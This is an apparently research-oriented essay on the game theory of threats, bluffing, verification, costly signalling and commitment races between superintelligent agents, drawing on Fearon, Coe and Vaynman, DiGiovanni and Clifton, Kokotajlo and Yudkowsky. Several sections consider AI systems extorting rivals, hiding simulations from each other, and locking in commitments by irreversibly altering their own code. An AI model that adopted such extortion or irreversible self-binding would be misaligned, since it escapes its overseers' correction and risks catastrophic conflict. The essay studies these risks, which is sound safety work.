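A bound agent gets 50 one time in five and otherwise nothing, for an average of 10, while an agent that makes no threat has 30. No agent would bind itself on purpose if it expected to be doubted this often, so the bound agents in the model must have become bound for another reason, such as a design flaw or a mistaken belief that A would know they were bound.

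Raising the penalty for a failed bluff would make A yield more often but would not reduce bluffing, because A's payoffs alone determine how many threats must be real. If a bluffer lost 20 when called, A would yield to half of all threats, and destruction would follow in 5% of encounters.

B's threat is real only if its weapon works and B is committed to using it, so A has to multiply the two probabilities. If A thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the weapon works, and a 0.5 chance that B is committed to using it if it does, the threat is real with probability 0.25. A then refuses. A convincing test of the weapon would raise the probability to 0.5, and A would yield even though it had learned nothing about B's commitment.

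### What proof would change

If bound agents could prove it, A would yield to every threat that came with proof and refuse all others. Nobody would bluff, and in this model no threat would end in destruction. But a bound agent would receive 50 instead of the 30 it could get without a threat, so unbound agents would have a reason to bind themselves.

| | Encounters with a threat | Threats A yields to | Encounters ending in destruction | A's average payoff |
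|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proof possible, 10% bound | 35% | 20% | 8% | 63 |
| Proof possible, 10% bound | 10% | 100% | 0% | 68 |
| Proof possible, all bound | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50 |

A gains from verification as long as fewer than 35% of the agents it meets have bound themselves. Above 35%, A would do better if nobody could prove anything, even with the 8% chance of destruction. B benefits from binding itself if doing so uses up less than 20 of its payoff, so the share would probably rise past 35% unless binding used up more than that or A changed how it responds to threats.

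The same proof would make A's threat of retaliation believable. But it's hard to limit verification to deterrent threats, because the inspector checks the same thing when the threat is extortion.

When agents can prove their claims, silence is also evidence. The agents with the best evidence disclose it, which makes those that stay silent look worse. The best of the silent agents then disclose too, and so on, until only the worst have any reason to stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. A small cost of disclosure need not prevent it. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models managers whose disclosures affect the price of their firm, and finds that full disclosure remains an equilibrium unless disclosing would leave some managers worse off than if everyone believed the worst of them. There may also be equilibria in which some managers stay silent.

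Unravelling can also fail if observers are unsure whether an agent can prove anything. This may be the usual case between superintelligences of different designs. An agent that offers no proof might be bluffing, or it might be bound to carry out its threat but too complicated for A to read.

### Costly signals

An agent that cannot prove its commitment directly can signal it by doing something a bluffer would be unwilling to do. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to do this. A leader ties hands by creating a penalty that he will suffer only if he later fails to carry out the threat, such as anger among voters at home. A leader sinks costs by immediately using resources that he cannot recover whatever happens, for example by mobilising troops.

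B could try to prove that it is bound to its threat by burning resources in front of A. If A yielded to anyone who had burned enough, a bluffer would gain 20 minus what it had burned, so A would have to require more than 20 to keep bluffers out. A bound agent would still burn that much, since A would otherwise probably refuse and leave it with nothing. But the burning would use up everything the extortion gained, leaving the bound agent with slightly less than 30 after A yielded, so it would have done better never to bind itself.

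This also limits what sunk costs can do for deterrence. If A's threat stops B from seizing 20, A saves 20 even if it isn't bound to retaliate. A bluffing A would therefore be willing to burn up to 20 to make its threat believable. To show that it wasn't bluffing, A would have to burn more than that, which would leave it no better off than if it had let B take the 20.

B gives up less by tying its hands, if the threat works. B could back its demand with a deposit, as A could back its threat of retaliation. With a deposit of more than 30, B would rather destroy everything than back down. If A yields, B gets the deposit back and keeps the full 50. But if A refuses, perhaps because it misjudges the deposit, everything is destroyed. Posting the deposit is worthwhile for B whenever it thinks the chance of refusal is below 40%, so B could accept a nearly 40% risk of destroying everything.

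In Fearon's models, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though the ability to do so creates a greater risk of war. They never bluff with either signal. Fearon was puzzled that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the models does not seem to operate in every real crisis.

One possible answer is that many signals do both things at once. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, notes that a state must pay for mobilisation whatever happens, but that mobilisation also raises its chance of winning a war. In his model, which includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. A and B would have the same difficulty if they signalled by building weapons, because neither could tell whether the other was demonstrating its resolve or just preparing to fight.

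Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two types, installment costs and reducible costs, and tests all four in experiments. Each type could make a threat more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. The experiments don't show how an artificial agent would read such signals. If two agents have different goals, A can't learn much from seeing B destroy something unless A knows how much B valued it. Destroying resources that both can use, such as energy or matter, would send the clearest signal.

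### Disclosing only to an agent that has bound itself

Sometimes an agent could prove its strength but has good reason not to. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, inspectors who came to assess a country's army would also find its weak point.

Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting over it. A weak B would win a war with probability 0.3 and a strong B with probability 0.6, so war is worth 20 to a weak B and 50 to a strong one. A does not know which it faces, but thinks the chance that B is strong is 0.25. If A offers 50, B accepts either way and A keeps 50. If A offers 20, a weak B accepts and A keeps 80, while a strong B fights and leaves A with 30 on average. A expects 67.5 from the low offer and 50 from the high one, so it offers 20, and they go to war whenever B is strong.

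A strong B would like to prove its strength, since A would then offer 50. But suppose A also learned where B was vulnerable and could launch a surprise attack that reduced B's payoff by 8. B would end up with 42, less than it expects from war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each agent submits a commitment device that examines the other's device before releasing any private information. B's device would open B's records only if A's device was bound to offer a strong B 60 and not to attack the weak point. If A submits such a device, B discloses, A keeps 40, and both are 10 better off than if they had fought. If A submits a different one, it learns nothing and is punished. Withholding the information also helps B punish A, because A might be able to use it to defend itself.

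They prove that such devices can support any feasible division in which each agent, knowing its own private information but not the other's, expects at least the lowest payoff the other could force on it. This includes every such division that wastes nothing. Earlier models of conditional commitment lacked verified disclosure, so they could support only terms that gave nobody a reason to lie. A weak B would lie to get the 60 meant for a strong B, so those models could not support this agreement.

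B would not need a conditional device if it could reveal its strength without also revealing its weak point. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the work, shows that a strong B would then prove its strength, and A would correctly infer weakness from silence.

The devices do not determine the terms of the bargain. If A gives a strong B 60 and a weak B 30, A averages 62.5, which is less than it expected from making the low offer and occasionally going to war. A would prefer a device that gave B only slightly more than war would and left A with about 72.5 on average. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that agents would need to coordinate on a target, or be flexible about it, to avoid failing to reach a bargain.

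They also describe a program that could carry out the scheme without requiring the other side's program to be identical. It extends Oesterheld's method, which simulates the other program but, with a small probability, cooperates unconditionally. That probability leaves some room for cheating. If the most any agent could gain is 100, their bound on the benefit of cheating is about 2 at a probability of 1% and about 11 at 5%. The program must also hide from the other side whether it is running a simulation, because a program that could detect the simulation could cooperate in it and defect in reality.

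The scheme has three weak points:

- *The device may not be in control.* The proof assumes that each agent really is governed by the device it submits, and that nobody can disclose something false.
- *The code may reveal the secret.* To check A's device, B has to read A's code, which may contain the private information that A was trying to protect. Agents could keep their strategy and their secrets in separate modules. Alternatively, they could put copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies read each other and report only the results. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything that another agent's device had refused to disclose. Both sides would have to trust the box.
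- *The devices may be incompatible.* Two agents that developed separately may have no way to read each other's commitments, particularly if these are implicit in large neural networks. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises the same concern and adds that requiring agents to share their source code may be impractical.

DiGiovanni and Clifton present the scheme as an ideal standard and say that no present institution or AI system meets its requirements.

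### When inspection helps an attacker

The weak point in that example is an instance of a wider problem, which Coe and Vaynman argue is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. Monitoring under any such agreement must be good enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring side would rather attack than keep the agreement.

In the example, A's threat deters B from a breach if the chance of retaliation is above 0.4. If there is a 0.49 chance that A's weapons survive and A uses them, A must detect a breach with a probability of at least 0.82. If A's own sensors are not that reliable, B has to let inspectors in.

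The inspectors may also learn things that help A in a war. If this raises A's chance of winning by more than 0.1, war is worth more than 70 to A, and A would rather fight than accept the existing division. B could offer A a larger share, but would not offer more than 80, because it could instead expel the inspectors and fight for its original 20. If the necessary inspections would raise A's chance of winning by more than 0.2, no division satisfies both sides, even though both would prefer an agreement to war.

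Inspecting the threat itself can backfire in the same way. Suppose B puts the chances that A detects a breach, still has its weapons and is willing to use them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The product is 0.378, too low to deter B. A could let B examine its weapons and their controls, which might convince B that A was certain to use them. But if the inspection also revealed where the weapons were, and B could then cut their chance of survival to 0.4, the product would fall to 0.36. The inspection helps A only if the chance of survival stays above 0.42, and deters B only if it stays above 0.44.

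Iraq shows how this can go wrong for both sides. After the Gulf War it obstructed the most intrusive inspections of its weapons programmes, although it had suspended those programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq feared the United States would use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow its government. The inspections never provided enough reassurance, which contributed to the 2003 war. Anyone who used the logic of unravelling to infer from Iraq's refusals that it was still running the programmes would have been wrong.

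Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not land or air forces. Spies could count ships under construction, but other limits would have needed inspections that Britain feared would expose its weaknesses. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. These cases fit the theory well, though Coe and Vaynman selected them, and governments had other reasons to refuse inspection.

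The problem is worst when evidence of compliance is kept close to other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs, which inspectors can check at a few large plants, with a ban on assembling the bombs, which might require visits to many military bases. They also expect cyberweapons to be harder to limit than warships. A superintelligence might be an extreme case, since its commitments, plans and knowledge of its own weaknesses could all be stored in the same network.

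In their model, an agreement is always possible if inspection gives no military advantage, however tempting it is to cheat, and monitoring never has to be perfect. The obstacle to agreement is that the inspecting side cannot commit to not exploiting what it learns. DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices would make this commitment possible, but B would first have to verify A's device, and A may have its own reasons not to let B inspect it.

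### False alarms

Coe and Vaynman assume that A may miss a breach but never detects one that did not happen. Real sensors make both kinds of error, and if breaches are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber true alarms.

Suppose B breaches the agreement in one year out of 100. A's sensors detect 90% of breaches and give a false alarm in 2% of the years without one. Over 1,000 years, A would get about 9 real alarms from 10 breaches and about 20 false alarms in the other 990 years, so roughly 69% of alarms would be false. If deterrence improved and B breached only once in 1,000 years, about 96% of alarms would be false.

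A can't ignore the alarms, because B would then be free to cheat. To deter B, A has to punish it after an alarm even when A believes B is probably innocent. This makes severe punishments dangerous. If A answered every alarm by destroying everything, there would be a 50% chance of destruction within about 35 years, even if B always complied.

*Limiting the punishment.* By Myerson's rule, a penalty deters B only to the extent that a breach makes punishment more likely. If A always punishes after an alarm, a breach raises the chance of punishment from 0.02 to 0.9, a difference of 0.88. To deter a breach worth 20, the penalty must therefore be above 20 / 0.88, or about 22.7. A penalty of 23 would be enough, and an innocent B would lose an average of 0.46 a year. A penalty of 50 would more than double this loss without preventing any more breaches of that size.

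But a penalty of 23 would not deter B from a breach worth 30, which would require a penalty of at least 34. B could also disguise a breach as an event that often causes false alarms. If the sensors detected a disguised breach only 30% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 71. A therefore has to choose between small penalties, which often punish B unjustly and still leave some breaches undeterred, and larger penalties, which do more harm when the sensors are wrong.

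Limits on punishment also help prevent escalation. If B has kept the agreement, A's punishment may look to B like an unprovoked attack. If B then punishes A in turn, each will think the other started the conflict. If they agree in advance on the size and length of a penalty, B has less reason to mistake it for the start of a war.

The penalty could be a payment from B to A, so that a mistake would destroy nothing. But A would then profit from false alarms and might invent them. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) studies a related problem among firms that agree to share information about their computer security. Each firm has only its own noisy evidence about whether the others are complying. If the firms are patient and can communicate, they can sustain nearly full cooperation by reporting their evidence truthfully and basing later decisions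 only on the combined public reports. This result holds only if the evidence is informative enough and the firms keep dealing with each other, so it offers no protection against a single decisive breach.

A could delay punishing B until a second, independent check confirmed the breach. If the second check is as accurate as the first, both will falsely report a breach only once in 2,500 years, and both will detect a real one 81% of the time. A penalty of 25 would then be enough to deter a breach worth 20. The benefit is much smaller if the same fault can mislead both checks.

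Waiting also gives B time to gain more from a breach. If the second check takes a year and B gains another 20 during it, the penalty has to be almost 50. A can tolerate delay when a breach is slow and reversible, such as a gradual seizure of territory. Delay is most dangerous when the first alarm might mean an attack on A's weapons, because A may have nothing left to retaliate with by the time it confirms the alarm.

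## Incompatible commitments made before either side knows

An agent that can prove it is committed to a demand benefits only if its rival can still give way. Two agents that both want this advantage may rush to commit before either learns what the other has done.

### Why agents would hurry

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, described how incompatible commitments could arise between agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent threatens others whenever it expects them to give in without retaliating. It also gives in to credible threats, unless it has a reputation worth protecting. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely dictate the terms, so each wants to commit first.

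Which agent counts as first depends on what each one knows, not on when each one commits. A is first if A chose without knowing of B's commitment and B knows of A's when B chooses. B can learn of A's commitment by observing or predicting it. Thinking hard about a rival can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage, because it may discover a commitment that it would then give in to.

Suppose A and B would split 100 equally if both took their time, but an agent that commits itself while the other is still thinking gets 60. Hurrying carries a 10% chance of an oversight that loses the agent 40. An agent that hurries while its rival is still thinking therefore gets 60 − 4 = 56 on average, compared with 50 if it waits. Each agent gains by hurrying if the other doesn't, but both would be better off if neither hurried than if both did.

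Commitments can cause a disaster even when neither side is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. They meet many years later and end up in all-out war.

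The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can be very close. If two sides are dividing 100 units, A values x units at √x, B values every unit equally, and failure would leave both with nothing, the Nash solution gives A 33.3 and B 66.7, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 38.2 and B 61.8. If A has bound itself to the second and B to the first, their claims add up to 104.9, and they would fight over about 5 units even though each demanded only what it considered fair.

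### A game with one chance to lock in

Suppose A and B value every unit equally, and each can either lock in a demand for 60 or stay flexible. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. If both lock in, they fight and each ends up with −20.

| | B stays flexible | B locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | A 50, B 50 | A 40, B 60 |
| A locks in 60 | A 60, B 40 | A −20, B −20 |

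A does best to lock in if B is flexible and to stay flexible if B has locked in. There are therefore two equilibria in which one agent locks in and the other gives way, but nothing in the game determines which agent that will be. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. If B locks in with probability p, A expects

- from locking in: 60(1 − p) − 20p = 60 − 80p
- from staying flexible: 50(1 − p) + 40p = 50 − 10p

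These are equal when p is 1/7. Each agent then locks in with probability 1/7, so both lock in and fight with probability 1/49, or about 2%. Each expects 48.6, only slightly less than the 50 it would get if neither could lock in.

That low rate of conflict depends on both agents estimating p correctly. Suppose each slightly underestimates the chance that the other will lock in, putting it at 10%. Locking in then seems to be worth 52 and staying flexible 49, so both lock in and conflict is certain. If each slightly overestimates the chance, putting it at 20%, locking in seems to be worth 44 and staying flexible 48, so both stay flexible and split the resources equally. If half of all such agents made the first error and half made the second, a quarter of encounters between them would end in conflict, and the average payoff would fall to 32.5.

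Larger demands also make conflict more likely. If the agents could lock in 90 instead of 60, each would do so with probability 4/7 in the mixed equilibrium, and they would fight about a third of the time. A worse war makes conflict less likely if the agents judge each other correctly. If conflict left each with −100, they would lock in 60 only one time in 15 and fight less than 0.5% of the time. But if each agent thought the other would almost certainly give way, both would still lock in, and they would lose far more.

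### Commitments that can fail or be withdrawn

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, built on Schelling's work to develop an economic model in which two bargainers make demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each side privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then chooses whether to stand firm or accept the other's terms. According to Dutta's (2011) summary in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, disagreement can occur in this model, and it is possible in every equilibrium when a large loss from backing down is unlikely.

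Weak commitments make the risk of a fight unavoidable. Suppose an attempt to lock in 60 holds only 10% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent flexible. Even if B always tries, the chance that it is bound is below the 1/7 threshold, so A gains by trying too. The same is true for B, so both always try, and they fight the 1% of the time that both attempts hold. If attempts never failed, one agent might have stayed flexible for fear that the other was bound.

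The risk can be much larger when agents choose their own demands. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008), each bargainer can give up a small part of its payoff to attempt a binding commitment. They repeatedly eliminate every strategy that does worse than some other strategy whatever the rival does. If attempts always succeed, three outcomes remain: one side gets everything, the other side gets everything, or there is a high probability of conflict. If each attempt succeeds with probability q below 1, the only remaining outcome is that both sides attempt a commitment and clash with probability q².

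Suppose A and B are bargaining over 100 units, and each can try to bind itself to demanding all of them. Trying uses up 1 unit, and conflict leaves both with nothing. If B is bound, A gets nothing whether it gives way or fights, so A risks only the 1 unit it uses to try. If B's attempt fails, A gets 100 if it is bound and 50 if it is flexible. When attempts succeed 90% of the time, A expects 8.5 if it tries and 5 if it doesn't. Both therefore try, and 81% of the time both succeed and fight. The small loss from trying does not prevent this, and a small chance of failure makes the race harder to avoid because it gives each side a reason to try even when it expects the other to try.

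A substantial penalty for locking in does reduce conflict. In the game with a demand for 60, a penalty of 5 halves the probability that each agent locks in and reduces the rate of conflict to about 0.5%. No agent locks in if the penalty is above 10, because a successful lock-in gains only 10 more than an equal split.

Being able to withdraw a commitment helps if both sides know the penalties for withdrawing. Suppose both have locked in demands for 60, and the penalty for backing down is 5 for A and 70 for B. B will stand firm, and A will back down and end up with 35 instead of −20. If A had known this beforehand, it would have stayed flexible and kept 40. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports that models typically produce no waste when the penalties are known and each side deliberately chooses whether to withdraw, although commitment can still change who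 gets what. In Crawford's model, by contrast, each side may stand firm in the mistaken hope that the other's penalty is small.

Commitments may also fade over time. In a later model, from *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), bargainers make incompatible commitments that can lapse at random, and they reach agreement when one commitment lapses. The faster the commitments lapse, the more equal the terms. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* shows that as both sides' power to commit falls towards zero, the outcome approaches a version of Nash's solution that allows for unequal bargaining power. Short-lived commitments are therefore fairly safe if a dispute only delays agreement, but less safe if A and B start destroying things as soon as they find that their demands clash.

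Kokotajlo expects AI systems to make lasting commitments much more easily than people do, which is more worrying in light of these models. A human can rarely become determined to take revenge for life just by deciding to, but an AI system might do so by altering its own code. If it cannot undo the change, it can no longer back down, and that protection is lost.

Chlaß and Miettinen tested commitments in an experiment in which pairs of people divided 12 euros. One player proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. When only the responder could commit in advance to a minimum, a purely self-interested responder would have demanded 10 euros, but responders demanded about half. When both players could commit, both tended to choose half, and in the later rounds pairs wasted almost none of the money.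 Results were worse in the version without commitments, where responders often rejected low offers.

People with a shared idea of fairness can evidently make commitments at the same time without clashing. But half of 12 euros is an obvious target, and the players had several rounds against different partners to learn what others would demand. Two superintelligences that meet once might have no such target. A and B could not agree on whether an equal split means 50 each or an equal division of what they save by avoiding war.

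Adding agents can make the problem worse if all of them must consent. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* examines players who can declare that they will reject any proposal that gives them less than some minimum. These declarations bind with a fixed probability. When agreement must be unanimous, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if there are few enough players and the declarations are likely enough to bind. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can leave out a player who demands too much. Superintelligences could rarely use majority rule, since an outvoted agent with enough weapons could still start a war.

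### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that such races arise only between agents that respond foolishly to a rival's commitment. A capable agent would not give a rival more for having moved first. If the rival demanded too much, the agent would reject the demand just often enough that the rival gained nothing by making it. In the lock-in game, if A demanded 60, B could accept with a probability slightly below 7/8. Locking in would then earn A just under 50 on average, so A would have no reason to do it.

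The reply works if A knows B's policy and responds to it. But suppose A has to choose before it knows which kind of agent B is, and one agent in ten always gives way. Locking in then gains A about 51 on average, so A does it, and the other nine in ten sometimes have to fight. They could remove this incentive by refusing about 14% of the time instead of 12.5%, but they would need to know how common A thinks agents that always give way are.

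DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), objects more generally that an agent that adopts a fair policy is counting on its rival to adjust to that policy while refusing to adjust to the rival's. The rival can reason the same way and commit to a larger demand, hoping that others will adjust to it. Capable agents would avoid this clash if nearly all of them adopted the same fair policy, but DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect that.

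Kokotajlo agrees that fully rational agents would probably handle the problem well. He is less confident that the systems people build will be that rational, at least by the time they commit. An agent under pressure to bind itself early may do so while it is still less wise than its designers, and if the commitment holds, becoming more intelligent later may be of little use. A system foolish enough to accept the argument "commit now, before the others do" might also accept many similar arguments, and so be too incompetent to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes that this is true but would not count on it.

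A could commit to resisting any demand that fails some standard of reasonableness. If that standard allowed both Nash's solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, this would prevent the war that follows when each side commits to a different one. B would then have a reason to choose whichever solution suited it best. In the earlier example, A would always get 33.3 instead of 38.2, but losing about 5 is much better than war.

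Writing the list of exceptions is harder. If the list is too short, A will fight rivals whose principles it has not thought of. If A keeps thinking about what to add, it may realise that a certain kind of rival will threaten it whatever it does. If A cares only about consequences, it would then make an exception for that rival, and so give in. As Kokotajlo points out, a conditional commitment is still a commitment, so A still has to decide how long to think before making it.

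An updateless agent might seem not to need to rush into commitments, because it could study the situation first and then do what it would have wanted to commit to earlier. *Open-minded updatelessness* adds that such an agent should revise its starting beliefs when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered. For example, an agent that learns of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution for the first time could reconsider its definition of bullying.

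DiGiovanni accepts that this could correct oversights but argues that it leaves the central problem in place. Each agent still wants its demand not to depend on the other's, because an agent that adjusts to its rival loses bargaining power. Two updateless agents are therefore still playing the game in which neither sees the other's choice before making its own, with their starting beliefs replacing the race to commit. If A and B each started out believing there was a 10% chance that the other would lock in, both would adopt a policy of demanding 60. An ordinary agent would give way and keep 40 if it saw that its rival was already committed, but an updateless agent would still demand 60, because a policy of giving way to commitments would have encouraged the rival to make one.

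It is also hard for agents to decide what to learn about each other. Agent A needs information about agent B to choose a good policy, but a policy that responds to what B has done gives B some control over A. Agents could avoid disaster if they began with similar and accurate beliefs about each other, but they could not create such beliefs by refusing to act on what they learned.

DiGiovanni distinguishes bargaining from problems in which everyone agrees on the best outcome and only has to find a way to reach it. Two agents in a prisoner's dilemma can each commit to cooperate if the other does, and better commitment technology helps them do it. But when A wants a 60 to 40 split and B wants 40 to 60, the same technology lets each insist on its own choice. An agent could therefore be excellent at science, planning and ordinary cooperation and still be bad at avoiding this kind of clash.

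How well a bargaining method works depends on how the other agents bargain, so there is no single best method for agents to discover, as there may be for an engineering problem. An agent whose past rivals usually gave way has reason to make large demands, while one that has met stubborn rivals has reason to be cautious. Two agents could each learn correctly from experience and still reach incompatible policies. They may also face a decisive bargain long before they are as capable as they could become.

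Even so, DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. Fair demands are safer than aggressive ones because more kinds of agents will accept them. DiGiovanni therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about how confident one can be that they will avoid it. Clashes might be rare, but even a 2% chance of conflict would matter if it could destroy most of what both sides value.

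*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligence could resist a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Its author reported a potentially fatal flaw within days, and now defends only the narrower claim that a small overlap between two demands need not escalate to disaster.

Agents could also study bargaining in general and put off thinking about what particular rivals might commit to. This would give them time to find better policies before they learned anything that might make them feel forced to concede. The approach would work best if most agents followed it. But an agent that expected its rivals to wait would again have a reason to commit early, and it might discover this reason just by studying bargaining in general.

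## Policies of refusing to give in to threats

An agent could try to escape this race by never yielding to threats. If its rivals know this, they gain nothing by committing to carry out a threat. Parfit's islander freed himself in this way when he became a threat-ignorer.

### When refusing protects an agent

Suppose B can bind itself to destroying everything unless A accepts 50 instead of 70. If A always yields, B will make the threat, and A will get 50. If A never yields and B knows this, B can either make no threat and get 30, or make one and get nothing. So B makes no threat, and A keeps 70 without having to refuse.

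In *How to Give in to Threats Without Incentivizing Them*, Samin (2024) expects capable agents to see this and rarely threaten each other. The argument has three premises, and if any of them is false, A's policy can do more harm than good.

*B knows A's policy.* B gets 50 if A yields and nothing if A refuses, so it makes the threat whenever it thinks the chance of A yielding is above 0.6. Suppose A's policy is to refuse, but B does not know this and believes that 80% of agents in A's position yield. B will then make the threat, A will refuse, and both will end up with nothing.

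*B responds to A's policy.* Some agents in B's position might make the threat and carry it out whatever A's policy was. A policy of never yielding deters only the others. By the same calculation as in the bluffing example, never yielding does better than always yielding only if the committed agents make up less than 2/7 of all agents in B's position.

A reader commenting on Samin's post gave the extreme example of a boulder rolling towards a car. Any sensible driver swerves, so agents have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Another reader added that an agent could send a minion with no authority to discuss terms, much as companies do with customer service staff. Samin replied that a driver should swerve for a boulder that nobody aimed, but not for one that somebody sent because they expected drivers to swerve. A can follow this advice only if it can tell the two apart.

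*A failed threat leaves B, the party making it, worse off.* A lender that repossesses a house after missed payments gets some of its money back, so a borrower who ignores the lender's warnings on principle loses the house. Samin doesn't count these warnings as threats, because the lender would repossess even if it had no hope of influencing the borrower.

Even if all three premises hold, the policy may fail. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee that the target will refuse, and so give up. But the threatener might equally well commit to carrying out the threat, and the target might foresee that and yield. Each policy works only if the other side adapts to it, which is again the problem of rival lock-ins.

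### The threat that protects the agreement

A policy of ignoring threats also creates a difficulty for A and B, because their agreement rests on a threat. If B seizes 20, A keeps 50 by doing nothing but only 40 by retaliating. A would retaliate only because it had hoped the threat of retaliation would restrain B. If B ignores all such threats, it seizes the 20. When all agents ignore all threats, they prevent extortion but also lose the ability to deter profitable breaches.

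Samin takes a similar view of criminal punishment. He thinks it makes sense to imprison people so that they cannot commit more crimes, but that punishment meant only to deter would not work on smarter agents. By the same reasoning, A could disarm B after a breach if that prevented another one, but could not deter B with a penalty that achieved nothing else.

One reader objected that a state has its own reason to punish, because others are watching. If preventing crime benefits everyone, they argued, a smarter population should be at least as good at making punishment work. According to another comment in the same discussion, a nuclear power should be very transparent that it will answer a nuclear strike with one of its own, which is a purely deterrent threat.

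A and B would therefore each need a policy with an exception, so that they refuse extortion but take the other's threat of retaliation seriously.

### What each side would have done otherwise

Extortion and trade can have identical payoffs. In both, one agent pays another to choose something better for the payer. *Factors of extortion scenarios* separates them by comparing each proposal with a "default option":

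- in trade, both agents do better than under the default;
- in extortion, one agent threatens to make the other worse off than under the default unless it hands something over;
- in retaliation, an agent does harm that leaves both worse off, but only after the other has done something harmful or uncooperative.

One possible default is what each agent would do if it pursued its own interests. Without A's threat, B would seize 20 and end up with 50. Relative to that default, A is extorting B, because it threatens to leave B with nothing unless B gives up 20. A's threat counts as retaliation only if the default is that B keeps the agreement.

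The essay recognises this problem in laws that punish bystanders for failing to help in an emergency. Such a law is technically extortion of an egoist, who would by default walk past. The essay suggests that people accept these laws because the average person is better off with them. Judging threats by whether they benefit the average person would favour retaliation over extortion in a large population whose members did not know which side of a threat they would be on. This test is less useful to two agents that know exactly which weapons each has.

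In his essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1969) distinguished threats from offers by comparing them with the normal and expected course of events. A proposal is a threat if it makes refusal worse for the recipient than that baseline, and an offer if it makes compliance better. But "expected" can mean what usually happens or what morally ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what the owner usually does, but a threat compared with what he ought to do.

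Nozick tentatively suggested using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. That gives the right answer for the slave, but A and B make proposals to each other. If each may choose the baseline it prefers, each can classify the other's demands as threats.

Suppose a baker can either sell a loaf to Alice or throw it away, and the loaf is worth $5 to her and nothing to him. If he asks for $2, he is threatening to destroy the loaf unless she pays, even though he gains nothing by destroying it. An agent that refuses to reward such threats would pay one cent, just enough for the baker to prefer selling.

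The ingredients cost him $1, however. If he expects to be paid one cent, he won't bake, and Alice will go without a loaf she would gladly have bought. If he calls her before baking, his default is to do nothing, so she has to offer at least $1.01. The same price is therefore fair trade before the loaf exists but extortion afterwards. If Alice has only a 50% chance of wanting bread and pays only if she does, the price must be $2.02, which looks even more like extortion to someone who sees only the finished loaf.

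Setting the baseline before anyone has invested solves the baker's case fairly well, but A and B have no such earlier point to use. If A takes ordinary war as the baseline, it considers a 70 to 30 split fair and sees B as extorting 20 by threatening to fight for 50. If B takes equal shares as the baseline, it sees A as extorting 20 by threatening to fight for 70. If both have resolved never to give in to extortion, each refuses what it believes is a threat, and they go to war. A can then expect 60 and B can expect 20, which is 10 less for each than under the 70 to 30 split.

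The same thing can happen with two drivers heading toward each other. One proposes that they toss a coin to decide who swerves, and says he will go straight if the other refuses. The second driver calls this a threat, ignores it and goes straight.

### Refusing some of the time

An agent that may be wrong about who is threatening whom has reason not to refuse every threat outright. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, looked for a policy between yielding and refusing.

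In Yudkowsky's example, two agents play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. One agent insists on defecting in one round while the other cooperates throughout, which would leave the victim with 9 and the defector with 14. The victim would gain 1 by accepting these terms instead of constant mutual defection, but everyone who could read its policy would then demand the same terms.

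Yudkowsky's rule is to accept less than a fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. Suppose one agent believes that 12 each is fair, while the other sincerely believes that it should get 13 and the first agent 11. The first agent could still accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other. Both do better than the 8 they would get from constant defection. The second agent gets less than the 12 that the first considers fair, so it gains nothing from its self-serving idea of fairness.

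Samin explains a later version, from Yudkowsky's fiction, in which the responder randomizes. A proposer divides 10, the responder accepts or rejects, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. If 5 each is fair and the proposer offers 4 to keep 6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 5 and would have done better to offer 5.

| Offer | Left for the proposer | Highest chance of acceptance | Responder's expected payoff |
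|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | just under 83% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 7 | just under 71% | 2.1 |
| 1 | 9 | just under 56% | 0.6 |

A responder that rejected every offer below 5 would give proposers the same reason to be fair, but it would get nothing from proposers that made lower offers anyway.

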